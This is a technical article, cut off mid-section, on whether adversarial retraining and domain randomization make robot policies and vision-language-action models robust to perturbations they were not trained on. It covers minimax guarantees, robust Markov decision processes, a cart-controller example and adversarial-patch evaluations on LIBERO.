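# Whether adversarial retraining makes robot policies robust to perturbations they were not trained on

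## How robot policies are retrained against an adversary, and what counts as unseen

Adversarial retraining is meant to make a robot's control program less likely to fail when something disturbs the robot. Engineers search for disturbances that make the robot fail, such as a shove, an awkwardly placed object or an altered camera image, and then train the program further on those disturbances. The retrained program usually handles the kinds of disturbance it was trained on better than before. This doesn't show that it will handle other kinds better, which matters because nobody can list beforehand everything that will happen to a robot in a kitchen or a warehouse.

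Published results are hard to compare, partly because researchers use "unseen" to mean different things, such as a harder push, images found by a new adversarial search, or a different floor. Many who report robustness tested only the kind of disturbance they had trained on.

### Robot policies and vision-language-action models

A robot policy is a learned program that turns observations (camera images, joint angles or both) into actions, which are motor commands issued several times a second or faster. Researchers score a policy by its expected return, J, which is the average total reward per attempt over many attempts at a task. In manipulation, the reward is often binary. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 before that, and the attempt ends on success, so J is the success rate.

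Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs). *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes these as policies made by taking a vision-language model, which is already trained on images and text, and fine-tuning it on large collections of robot data. A VLA receives camera images and a written instruction, often along with the robot's joint angles, and outputs the next action or a short run of actions called a chunk. Training is mostly imitation. A person steers the robot through the task, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the person's action, given the same images and instruction. Good demonstrations contain few mistakes, and *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model trained only on such data does not learn how to recover from them. Adversarial retraining is one way to add the missing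 failures to the training data.

Five VLAs appear repeatedly in the experiments. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open model of 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations, that turns one image and an instruction into seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. OpenVLA-OFT is the same model after Kim and colleagues' revised fine-tuning, which makes it output a chunk of continuous actions in one pass. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and produces chunks of 50 actions by flow matching, a procedure that starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards a plausible motion. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) extended that model with data from other robots, the web and human supervisors' verbal instructions, so that it could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training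 data. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that trains on a single graphics processor and learned from fewer than 30,000 episodes shared by the robotics community. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model in Physical Intelligence's line, and findings about the five older models may not carry over to it.

Researchers apply perturbations to most of these models in LIBERO, Liu and colleagues' benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They usually use four suites of ten tasks. Spatial varies the position of a bowl, Object varies the item the robot must pick up, Goal varies the task within a fixed scene, and Long requires several steps in sequence. OpenVLA-OFT already averages a 97.1% success rate on the unmodified tasks, which leaves little room to measure improvement. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues,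 2025) therefore introduces 10,030 altered versions that change the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting pose, wording of the instruction, lighting, background or sensor noise. Changing only the starting pose reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% to 37.2% and π0's from 94.2% to 6.6%.

### The retraining loop

To begin adversarial retraining, an engineer picks a perturbation family, which is all the perturbations that one rule with adjustable parameters can produce, and a budget that caps their size. For example, the family could be pushes on a walking robot's torso, with a budget of 50 newtons. One or more families with their budgets make up the perturbation set, U.

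An adversary then searches U for the perturbation that harms the policy's performance most. For image changes, it can use gradients through the network to adjust pixels in the direction that makes the resulting action worse. Physics simulators often have no usable gradient, so the adversary may instead try many perturbations and keep the most harmful one, or it may be a second learned policy that is rewarded when the robot fails.

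The policy is then trained on the perturbations the search found. In reinforcement learning, the robot practises the task under the perturbation, and training reinforces behaviour that earns reward. Imitation learning requires examples of the correct action, and how hard these are to get depends on the perturbation. Noise in the camera image doesn't change the scene, so the old demonstration is still correct. If a bowl has been moved, the old demonstration no longer fits the scene, and someone has to produce a new successful run. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful trajectories in altered LIBERO scenes for this kind of retraining experiment, but they drew the alterations from an automatic generator and did not search for the worst ones.

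Then the search starts again, because the new policy has new weak points. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) brought this loop into robot learning in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They warn that a policy facing a fixed adversary can overfit to it, so they train the policy for some iterations while the adversary stays frozen, then train the adversary against the frozen policy. They also explain that the budget must be chosen carefully, because very large forces make learning unstable, and a strong enough adversary can make the task impossible, which teaches the policy nothing.

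*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes an automatic search for deformed versions of an object that satisfy the user's constraints but make a pretrained manipulation policy fail. On a real arm, these shapes cut success from 90% to as low as 22.5%, and a single round of fine-tuning on a shape brought success on it back to as much as 90%. The policy also kept its performance on the original object. The success rate after fine-tuning is for the deformed shape the policy trained on, so it doesn't measure how well the policy handles other deformed shapes.

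In symbols, the aim of the loop is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u \in U}\ J(\pi, u)$$

where π ranges over policies and J(π, u) is the expected return of π while the perturbation u is acting. The adversary does the minimizing and the training does the maximizing. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, for instance, let the adversary falsify what the policy observes, and their U contains every falsification that shifts no component of the observation by more than a radius ε. An exact solution would put a floor under performance for every member of U, the minimax guarantee. Real training approximates both halves: the search returns a bad perturbation, with no proof that it is the worst, and the policy improves without reaching an optimum.

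### Domain randomization

The common alternative drops the search. In domain randomization, engineers draw perturbations at random from a distribution p and train on whatever comes up, so that the objective becomes an average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{u \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi, u)\,]$$

*Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a typical recipe: it multiplies the stiffness and damping of the robot's joints by a random factor between 0.3 and 3.0, fixed for each simulated copy of the robot, and adds small random noise to observations and actions at every control step. The same idea works for vision-language-action models (VLAs). *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) randomizes the background, lighting, distracting objects, table height and camera position. Varying table height and camera position helped most in transferring policies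 from simulation to a real robot.

Domain randomization and the minimax objective can rank the same two policies differently. Suppose U contains 100 equally likely directions from which someone might push a robot. Policy A always stays upright in 99 of them and always falls in the other, while policy B stays upright 90% of the time in every direction. Domain randomization ranks A higher because A averages 99% over U and B averages 90%. The minimax objective ranks B higher because B's minimum is 90% and A's is 0%. Some methods fall between the two. EPOpt, which *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) covers alongside adversarial training, optimizes the average over only the worst fraction of simulated conditions.

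Domain randomization raises the same open question. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, note that the policy can become robust along the dimensions that training randomizes, and that engineers typically set the distribution by hand. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomization can help when the real robot falls within or near the variations in training, but it does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions and can reduce precision if the ranges are too wide. Randomization is also a useful control for adversarial retraining. If random draws from U improve a policy on a held-out perturbation as much as adversarial retraining does, the gain comes from the variety in the data, and the adversary's search added nothing.

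### Five ways a perturbation can be unseen

The unseen perturbations closest to training are of the same kind the policy was trained on, but larger. For example, the benchmark of Fei and colleagues moves the camera back to between 1.01 and 2.00 times its normal distance from the scene. If a policy were retrained on distances up to 1.2 times normal, a test at 2.0 times would be unseen in this sense.

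A different search over the same set keeps the family and budget fixed and changes only which member of U the policy meets. This can matter a great deal, because retraining exposes the policy only to the few perturbations in U that one adversary found. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied adversarial patches, which are patterns optimized to disrupt a VLA when they appear in its camera image. An OpenVLA-OFT policy hardened against such patches on the LIBERO-Long tasks succeeded 85.2% of the time against patches optimized for the original policy, but only 43.8% of the time against patches that the same optimizer produced in a new run against the hardened policy. Such a new search against the hardened policy is called an adaptive attack.

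An unseen perturbation can also come from a different family in the same channel as the training perturbations. A channel is the route by which a disturbance reaches the robot, such as vision, language, action or physics. Changed lighting and image blur both reach the robot through its camera, but changing the lighting can't blur an image, so blur is a new family for a policy trained on lighting changes. In the physics channel, a slippery floor is a new family for a walking robot trained on pushes.

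A perturbation in a different input channel may even affect a different part of the system. For example, retraining a VLA against image patches gives no obvious reason to expect it to better handle an instruction that describes an object's use instead of naming it. *PerturBot* (2026) reports results consistent with this, although they concern perturbation during training in general, not adversarial search. Adding one type of training perturbation to π0.5 raised its grounding score for vision from 0.28 to 0.51 (grounding means, roughly, that behaviour depends on the relevant cue and not on a shortcut). The scores for language and action rose by only 0.02 each, which is within their margins of error.

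The last case is a combination of familiar perturbations, each of which the policy has encountered only separately. If two perturbations act independently, the success rate with both should be roughly the product of the separate rates. For example, a policy that always succeeds in normal conditions, 80% of the time with a moved camera and 70% of the time with sensor noise should succeed 56% of the time with both. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of perturbations, with 2,000 trials per condition, and found that the joint success rate was consistently below this product, after adjustment for the success rate in normal conditions. Zhang and colleagues report a starker case on LIBERO-Long, where an unhardened policy succeeded 68.4% of the time with a patch on the main camera, 48.2% with one on the wrist camera and 10.0% with both. The product rule would give about 35% for both.

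The label depends on how the experimenters defined U, the set of perturbations allowed in training. A patch in a new corner of the image counts as a different search if U contains every patch of a given area, but as a new family if U contains only patches in the lower left corner. A claim about unseen perturbations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the limits of U and the search that supplied the training examples.

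### What counts as transfer

Transfer is the change in performance on a held-out perturbation that hardening against a different one brings about. Write π₀ for the policy without hardening, π_U for the same policy after hardening on U, and v for a perturbation outside the training. Then

$$\text{transfer}(v) = J(\pi_U, v) - J(\pi_0, v)$$

The value can be negative. For a fair comparison, π₀ should have the same architecture and demonstrations as the retrained policy, and ideally the same amount of further training, since extra training on ordinary data might also improve a policy.

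The numbers are misleading without the subtraction, which is easy to forget. In the following invented example, a team retrains a robot arm's policy to withstand pushes, then tests it on three perturbations it was not trained on.

| Held-out perturbation | Success without hardening | Success after hardening | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer lights | 91% | 92% | +1 point |
| Heavier object in the gripper | 40% | 65% | +25 points |
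| Delayed motor commands | 70% | 58% | −12 points |

The hardened policy's highest success rate, 92%, was in dim light, but it did almost as well there before hardening. Only the middle row gives evidence of transfer, even though the success rate there is just 65%. In the last row, hardening lowered the success rate to 58%, which could be mistaken for partial robustness if reported without the rate before hardening.

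Similar success rates after retraining can hide very different gains. Fei and colleagues retrained a policy on altered scenes and measured 93.9% success under changed backgrounds and 92.8% under changed camera viewpoints. The comparison policy without that retraining scored 91.0% and 55.6%, so the gains were 2.9 and 37.2 points. Neither gain is transfer in the strict sense, because the same generator produced the alterations for both training and testing. A high baseline can also result from a defect. OpenVLA-OFT does well under reworded instructions, but when the same researchers deleted the instruction altogether, its success on the LIBERO-Object tasks hardly changed, because the policy was largely ignoring the text. If someone retrained it against image patches, a high score on reworded instructions would reflect that defect rather than robustness gained from the retraining.

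Detecting small differences also requires many trials. Zhang and colleagues run 500 episodes per condition, which is a lot for robotics. At success rates near 50%, the difference between two conditions still has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

### New tasks and mismatched sizes

A policy can also be tested on a new task under a familiar perturbation. Zhang and colleagues hardened a policy against patches on LIBERO-Spatial, recorded how the weights of its visual encoder had changed, and added that change to a separate policy specialized for LIBERO-Goal. With patches on both cameras, the Goal policy's success rate rose from 22.2% to 87.2%, although it had never trained on a patch. This is good evidence that a defence can transfer between tasks, but it does not show whether the defence works against a different kind of attack, because the kind of patch stayed the same. They also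 tested a different attack, on OpenVLA. A policy hardened on the Goal tasks themselves reached 60.4% against the type of patch it had trained on and 2.8% against another image attack, Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption. Without hardening, it scored zero against both.

Gains are also hard to compare across families of perturbations, because the sizes of the perturbations share no unit. For example, hardening a policy against pushes might raise its success rate by 20 points under a heavier payload and by 5 points under a tilted camera. This would not be evidence that the hardening transfers better to payloads if the tilt was so slight that the unhardened policy already succeeded 94% of the time, since it could then have gained at most 6 points.

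In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers against 32 attacks of five types. They recommend testing each type over a range of sizes. At the smallest size, a model trained against the attack should be about as accurate as one trained on clean images. At the largest, the attack should either greatly reduce the accuracy of even the models trained against it or alter the image enough to confuse a person. When they deliberately chose ranges of unequal strength, two of the five types looked more powerful than they did in the full results. They also found that training against strong elastic warping of the image improved accuracy against strong warping but lowered it against every other type of attack, a harm that testing at a single size would have hidden.

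A push is measured in newtons and a camera tilt in degrees, so the practical way to match them is by how much each lowers the policy's success rate before adversarial retraining. For example, the push and the tilt can be sized so that each reduces success to 50%. Fei and colleagues do something similar when they sort their altered tasks into five difficulty levels by how often four representative models succeed. The match holds only for the models used to make it. Changing the main camera's viewpoint hurts a policy with a wrist camera much less than one without, so two perturbations that are equally hard for the first policy can differ greatly in difficulty for the second.

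## What a minimax guarantee says about perturbations outside its set

The floor that a minimax guarantee puts under a policy π is the policy's lowest expected return over the perturbation set U:

$$V_U(\pi) = \min_{u \in U} J(\pi, u)$$

The guarantee is only that J(π, u) is at least V_U(π) for every u in U. Because J is an average, a policy with a guaranteed success rate of 90% can still fail one attempt in ten.

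A perturbation v outside U does not affect that minimum. Two walking policies could perform identically under every push in U, and so have the same V_U, while one copes with a slippery floor and the other always falls on it. V_U(π) alone therefore gives no lower bound on J(π, v). In *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006) state as an assumption of ordinary robust optimization that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the actual data fall within the chosen set. Any conclusion about v requires a further assumption that relates v to U.

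### What the guarantee requires inside the set

An adversary's search isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in U, so the success rate under attack is only an upper bound on the lowest success rate over U. If a robot stays standing 85% of the time under the worst push the adversary found, it might stay standing only 40% of the time under a push the adversary missed.

Finding the true minimum can be very hard, and the theory of robust Markov decision processes shows when it is feasible. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In the robust version, the engineer knows only that these probabilities lie in some set, and a policy's value is its lowest expected return over that set. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes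 with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently developed the main results. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that for general sets, even convex and compact ones, deciding whether a fixed policy's lowest expected return falls below a given number can be NP-hard. The proof converts a known NP-hard problem, deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, into a search for the worst transition probabilities.

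The calculation becomes manageable if the set is rectangular, which means that the adversary's choice in one state and action doesn't restrict its choices in any other. The worst case then breaks up into one small problem per state and action, and the best guaranteed value V satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in P(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \lambda V(s')\,]$$

where P(s, a) is the set of possible distributions for the next state s′, r is the reward and λ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. In a shorter conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui show that for suitable sets this costs only slightly more computing time than ordinary planning. But rectangularity can make the policy very cautious, as Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, point out. For example,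 a floor might be equally slippery everywhere, but a rectangular set lets the adversary choose the worst friction separately for each place where the robot steps.

These exact methods work through a list of states, which is impossible for a policy that reads camera images. Pinto and colleagues avoided solving for the equilibrium because the computation required by the standard methods grows exponentially with the number of possible actions, and used their alternating training instead. Nakanishi and colleagues describe the resulting policies as empirically robust but without theoretical guarantees. For most adversarially retrained robot policies, then, the minimax guarantee is a training goal that nobody has proved the policy meets, even for perturbations in U.

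The guarantee also depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulated return exceeds the real return by at most δ for every u in U, the real return is at least V_U(π) − δ across U, but engineers seldom know δ. Robust Markov decision processes can avoid the need to know δ by treating the model's error as the perturbation and building U from data. Grand-Clément notes that the guarantee then holds with at least the probability that U contains the true model.

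Iyengar constructs such a set from the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The set contains every distribution whose divergence from the observed frequencies is below a threshold, and the threshold shrinks as observations accumulate. Suppose a robot arm has dropped the object in 5 of 100 lifts. Iyengar's formula gives a 95% confidence set in which the highest drop rate is about 9.8%. With 50 drops in 1,000 lifts, the highest rate is about 6.4%. A policy that is optimal for the worst case in this set accounts for sampling error but not for a change in conditions. If all the lifts were of dry objects, the 95% confidence applies only to dry objects.

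### A controller that is optimal for pushes and fails with a stronger motor

A small example shows how a policy can have the best possible guarantee for one family of perturbations and fail completely on another. A cart should stay at position 0. Its position at one step is x, and its position at the next step is

$$x' = x + b\,a + w$$

where a is the motor command, b is the motor gain (how far the cart moves per unit of command) and w is a push of size at most W. The policy is a = −k·x, so the only thing to choose is k, the fraction of the error that the policy tries to correct in one step. During training b = 1, and U contains every sequence of pushes within the limit W.

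Substituting the policy into the equation gives x′ = (1 − bk)x + w. Each step multiplies the old error by 1 − bk and adds a new push. If that factor lies between −1 and 1, the largest error that the pushes can sustain is

$$E = \frac{W}{1 - |1 - bk|}$$

With b = 1, this is 2W for k = 0.5 and W for k = 1. No policy can do better than W, because the push arrives after the command and can always move the cart at least W from its target. So k = 1 is the exact minimax solution. The simulator is also perfect here and the worst case is known exactly, so the guarantee for pushes holds.

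Now suppose that someone replaces the motor with a stronger one.

| Motor gain b | Worst lasting error, k = 0.5 | Worst lasting error, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 2W | W |
| 1.5 | 1.33W | 2W |
| 1.9 | 1.05W | 10W |
| 2.5 | 1.33W | grows without limit |

At b = 2.5, the policy with k = 1 multiplies the error by −1.5 at every step. Even if nothing pushes the cart, a starting error of 1 cm becomes 1.5 cm on the other side, then 2.25 cm, and about 58 cm after ten steps. The policy with k = 0.5 multiplies the error by −0.25, so the error shrinks quickly. This policy's worst error is smaller with the stronger motor than with the motor it was designed for.

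In this case, training against pushes makes the policy less robust to changes in motor gain. The best response to pushes is to cancel the whole error at once (k = 1), which leaves little room for a motor that moves the cart further than expected. The cart is stable only while bk is between 0 and 2, so k = 1 tolerates gains below 2, while the gentler policy, k = 0.5, tolerates gains below 4. An engineer would get the gentler policy by minimizing the sum of x² + 2a² over time, an ordinary objective that penalizes both error and effort.

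If U also included motor gains from 1 to 2.5, the minimax choice would change to k = 4/7, and the worst error would be 1.75W at both ends of that range. The policy would gain a guarantee for the stronger motor but lose some of its protection against pushes with the original one. The trade-off theorems discussed later address whether hardening a policy against several families of perturbations always involves such a loss.

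Control engineers met a similar problem in the 1970s with linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which computes the controller with the lowest average cost for a linear system that has Gaussian noise in its motion and its sensors. They already knew that a related controller, which measures every state variable directly, stays stable even if its gain is wrong by a large factor. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin for such errors.

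Doyle's counterexample has two state variables and two design settings: q, the weight on errors in the state, and σ, the intensity of the noise that disturbs the motion. With both set to 1, the system becomes unstable if the motor gain rises by more than about 5.6%. With both set to 60, a rise of more than 1% is enough. Engineers had often raised these settings to make a controller less sensitive to errors, but here that made it more fragile. LQG control optimizes an average over noise, so it is closer to domain randomization than to adversarial retraining. Still, Doyle showed that a policy can be optimal for one family of disturbances, however strong the noise it is designed for, and have almost no tolerance for another.

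### New perturbations that act like old ones

The guarantee does extend to a perturbation outside the training family if it has the same effect on the robot as some member of U. Suppose the cart's position sensor reads x + e instead of x, where e is a constant offset. The command becomes −k(x + e), and with b = 1 the cart moves as follows:

$$x' = (1-k)\,x + (w - k\,e)$$

The offset has the same effect as an additional push of size k·|e|. Suppose training allowed pushes up to 10 cm, and the real cart experiences pushes up to 6 cm and a sensor offset of 4 cm. The policy with k = 1 then in effect faces pushes of at most 10 cm, so its guarantee applies even though training never included a faulty sensor. If the real pushes reach 10 cm, the offset raises the total to 14 cm, which is outside U.

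Pinto and colleagues base their method on this kind of equivalence, proposing that differences between training and deployment can be treated as extra forces. For example, higher friction could be represented as forces opposing motion at the contact points. They reason that a policy that withstands all such forces should also withstand the differences.

Almost any change in the physics can be written as an equivalent force, so the claim depends on the size of that force. With b = 2.5 and k = 1, the cart with the stronger motor moves as if the motor were normal and an extra push of −1.5x were acting on it. That push grows with the error and exceeds the limit W once the cart is more than two thirds of W from its target. For the claim to hold, the equivalent force has to stay within W in every state the policy reaches, and a policy that is starting to fail reaches states where the force is larger.

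The guarantee also requires the force to act where the adversary could push. In Pinto and colleagues' simulated one-legged hopper, the adversary pushes only on the foot. A heavier torso changes the forces on the torso, so nothing in that U matches it exactly, and only an experiment can show whether the policy handles it.

### Random mixtures and changes during an episode

The guarantee also covers perturbations drawn at random from U, whatever the distribution. If each episode (one attempt at the task) uses perturbation uᵢ with probability qᵢ, the expected return is

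$$\sum_i q_i\, J(\pi, u_i) \ \ge\ V_U(\pi)$$

since an average can't be lower than its lowest term. A true minimax policy therefore has a floor under every form of domain randomization over U, including distributions that its designers never considered.

The guarantee requires the perturbation to stay fixed for the whole episode. If it changes partway through, each step may match a perturbation in U while the sequence as a whole lies outside U. Grand-Clément gives an example of how much this can matter. At every second step, a policy picks one of two actions. One earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and the policy doesn't know in advance which. Without memory, it can do no better than choose at random every time, but with memory it can choose at random once, observe the result and pick the rewarding action from then on.

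With a discount factor of 0.9, the memoryless policy has a guaranteed return of 2.37 and the policy with memory has a guaranteed return of 4.29. If the two actions swap roles after the first attempt, the policy with memory picks the wrong action on every later attempt and its expected return falls to 0.45, while the memoryless policy still gets 2.37. U included both arrangements of rewards but not a switch from one to the other. A robot policy that estimates the floor's friction from its first few steps and then relies on that estimate could fail in the same way when the robot walks from carpet onto tile.

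Iyengar proves that the worst case is equally bad whether the adversary must keep its choice fixed or may change it at any time, provided that the set is rectangular and the policy applies the same rule at every step without using its history. Even without these assumptions, an adversary that may change its choice can do everything that one that must keep it fixed can, so Nilim and El Ghaoui use the worst case under changing conditions as a safe bound for fixed but unknown ones. Pinto and colleagues' adversary chooses a new force at every step, so their U includes sequences of changing pushes.

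### Perturbations close to the set

Another way to extend the guarantee is to assume that performance changes gradually. Suppose that J is L-Lipschitz in the perturbation, which means that moving the perturbation a distance d changes the expected return by at most L·d. Comparing v with the nearest member of U then gives

$$J(\pi, v) \ \ge\ V_U(\pi) - L \cdot \mathrm{dist}(v, U)$$

For example, take a robot that stays upright at least 90% of the time under pushes up to 50 newtons. If each additional newton lowers that rate by at most half a percentage point, the robot will stay upright at least 85% of the time at 60 newtons.

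L is hard to know because it has to hold all the way from U to v, and tests inside U can't confirm that. In the cart example with k = 1, the worst error at first rises by about W per unit of motor gain above 1. Extending that slope to a gain of 2.5 predicts a worst error of 2.5W. But the cart becomes unstable at a gain of 2, so the real error has no limit and no finite L covers the whole range.

Contact causes similar jumps in manipulation. If a gripper reaches for the handle of a mug, shifting the mug might make no difference until the fingers miss the handle. If success drops from 95% to zero between a shift of 10 mm and one of 12 mm, L must be at least 47.5 percentage points per millimetre. With U limited to shifts up to 10 mm and a floor of 95%, the inequality gives no useful bound beyond 12 mm, even for a policy that would recover and try again. The assumption also needs a distance between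 v and U. A harder push differs from the training pushes by some number of newtons, but there is no natural distance between a push and a change of lighting.

Ben-Tal and colleagues make gradual decline outside U a design requirement. They were concerned that if U includes everything physically possible, the solution could be far too pessimistic, or there could be no solution at all. They therefore let U describe the normal range of conditions and add a constraint that, outside U, the system may miss its requirements by no more than a chosen multiple of the distance from U. If that multiple grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary robust optimization. Ben-Tal and colleagues show how to compute these solutions for linear controllers of linear systems. The usual objective of adversarial retraining has no corresponding term, so it doesn't favour a policy that declines slowly outside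 U over one that collapses.

### Sets defined by size instead of form

The widest guarantees come from sets that limit how large a perturbation may be without specifying what kind it is. The classic example in control theory is the small-gain theorem. To apply it, an engineer needs to know only the amplification of the system's unknown part, which is the largest ratio of the size of its output signal to the size of its input signal. If that amplification times the amplification of the rest of the feedback loop is below 1, the whole system is stable. The unknown part could be a weak motor, a delay or a nonlinear effect that no one has modelled.

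For the cart, the box takes in the motor command and outputs the difference between what the real motor does and what a perfect one would do. The rest of the loop turns that difference back into a command, with an amplification of exactly 1 for any k above 0 and up to 1. So the cart is stable with any motor error whose amplification is below 1. For instance, a motor might carry out 60% of each command at once and the other 40% one step later. That error has an amplification of at most 0.8, so the theorem guarantees stability, even though U contained only pushes and no delays.

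The stronger motor with b = 2.5 has an error amplification of 1.5, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it. The theorem gives the same limit for k = 0.5 and k = 1, even though only the policy with k = 0.5 is stable with that motor. This is typical of sets defined by size, which cover many kinds of perturbation and often set a stricter limit than a particular perturbation requires. The theorem also guarantees only stability, and a stable robot can still drop the mug.

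H-infinity control uses the same measure for design, seeking the controller that minimizes the largest amplification from disturbances to errors. It inspired Pinto and colleagues, and *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (Bagnell, Ng and Schneider, 2001) connects it formally with Markov decision processes that have uncertain transitions. But borrowing the minimax idea doesn't provide the same broad guarantee, because an adversary that applies limited forces to a hopper's foot searches a much narrower set than all disturbances below a certain amplification. Engineers can routinely calculate amplification for linear systems, but for a large neural network that moves objects by contact, any provable bound would probably be too loose to use.

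In distributionally robust optimization, the set contains every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution, and the choice of distance determines which unexpected outcomes it covers. Iyengar's relative-entropy set excludes any distribution that gives any probability to an outcome that has none under the reference, because the divergence is then infinite. If the arm in the earlier example had dropped nothing in its 100 lifts, the set would contain only a drop rate of zero, however large the threshold. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a likelihood-based set that reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence and so allows outcomes that never occurred in the data.

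*Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty* (2022) covers sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Such a set can include new outcomes if they are close to familiar ones. For example, a distribution in the set could give substantial probability to an object landing 1 cm further away than any in the data, but only a very small probability to it landing on the other side of the room. But closeness depends on how the engineer describes the state. Two camera images of the same scene in different light can be far apart pixel by pixel, even though the robot should do the same thing in both.

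A guarantee of this kind can even come from training without an adversary. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that it maximizes a lower bound on the worst-case return over a particular set of altered physics. If p gives the transition probabilities in training and p̃ the altered ones, the set contains every p̃ for which

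$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \iint \frac{p(s' \mid s_t, a')}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t, a')}\, da'\, ds'\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where the expectation is over the policy's episodes in training. The adversary can spend the budget ε on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For discrete actions, ε is at least as large as the total entropy of the policy's actions over an episode, so a policy that varies its actions more is guaranteed to withstand a larger set of changes.

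The guarantee for a reward r holds only if the engineer trains on a more pessimistic reward, which uses the logarithm of r and adds a term for the randomness of the physics. That term can be hard to estimate unless the physics is equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine also warn that their set of perturbations differs from the relative-entropy and H-infinity sets, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to perturbations in those sets.

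In their experiments, these policies withstood changes they had not been trained on. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, the researchers searched for the worst direction to move the hole. Both the maximum-entropy policy and a standard one succeeded almost every time after small shifts. After shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and after larger shifts neither did. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard policy always took the same one.

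In another test, a robot that had learned to push a puck to a goal met an obstacle that was absent in training. The standard policy nearly always hit it, while the maximum-entropy policy often went around it. The theorem doesn't account for this success. If an obstacle blocks a movement that was common in training, p̃ is zero where p is positive, so the expression above becomes infinite and the obstacle falls outside the set for any finite ε.

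## The same kind of perturbation found by a different search

A hardened policy has trained only on the perturbations that its adversary found, so researchers check in three ways whether other members of U still make it fail. A replay test reuses perturbations that a search found against the original policy. A repeat search is an adaptive attack that runs the original search again on the hardened policy. The third test is a search with a different objective, which can target either the original policy or the hardened one. For example, if the training adversary searched for image patches that distort the policy's internal representation of the scene, the new search might look for patches that capture its attention.

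### Replaying a patch and searching again

Most of the evidence on VLAs comes from adversarial patches. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) and a defence against it. The patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or about 5%. EDPA targets the visual encoder, the part of a VLA that turns an image into lists of numbers called embeddings. It searches for a patch that moves these embeddings far from those of the clean image and weakens their match with the instruction.

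The defence retrains only the encoder. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the retrained one, v a clean image and v_δ the same image with a patch, training minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert E(v) - E_0(v)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert E(v_\delta) - E_0(v)\rVert^2$$

The left-hand term preserves the encoder's behaviour on clean images. The right-hand term trains it to embed patched images as if the patch were absent. The adversary keeps improving the patch during training, and restarts it from random noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder doesn't overfit to one pattern.

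In their study of defences that transfer between tasks, Zhang and colleagues used the repeat search described earlier to test this defence on OpenVLA-OFT with patches on both cameras. They ran the search for 50,000 steps, as they had for the old patches, and the new patches did much less damage on the Goal tasks than on the Long tasks.

| LIBERO tasks | Unhardened policy | Hardened, old patches | Hardened, new patches |
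|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 22.2% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long | 10.0% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

On the Goal tasks, 63 of the 74 points gained remain after the repeat search. On the Long tasks, only 34 of 75 remain, so a replay test alone would have made the benefit look more than twice as large. The lower figures may also be too high, because the search optimized the patch for each camera separately, and an adversary that designed both patches together might do more damage.

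A defence can also appear to work in a replay test without making the policy more robust. A patch is fitted to one set of weights, and almost any further training changes those weights. In a study with a different aim, Xu and colleagues measured this effect by optimizing patches on base models and applying them to versions fine-tuned on LIBERO without adversarial examples. These patches raised π0's average failure rate by 9.3 points, compared with 31.4 points for patches optimized on the fine-tuned model. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 27.0 and 62.0 points. Ordinary fine-tuning had removed more than half of the patches' effect in both models, even though both remained vulnerable to patches optimized on their new weights.

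### Patches with a different objective

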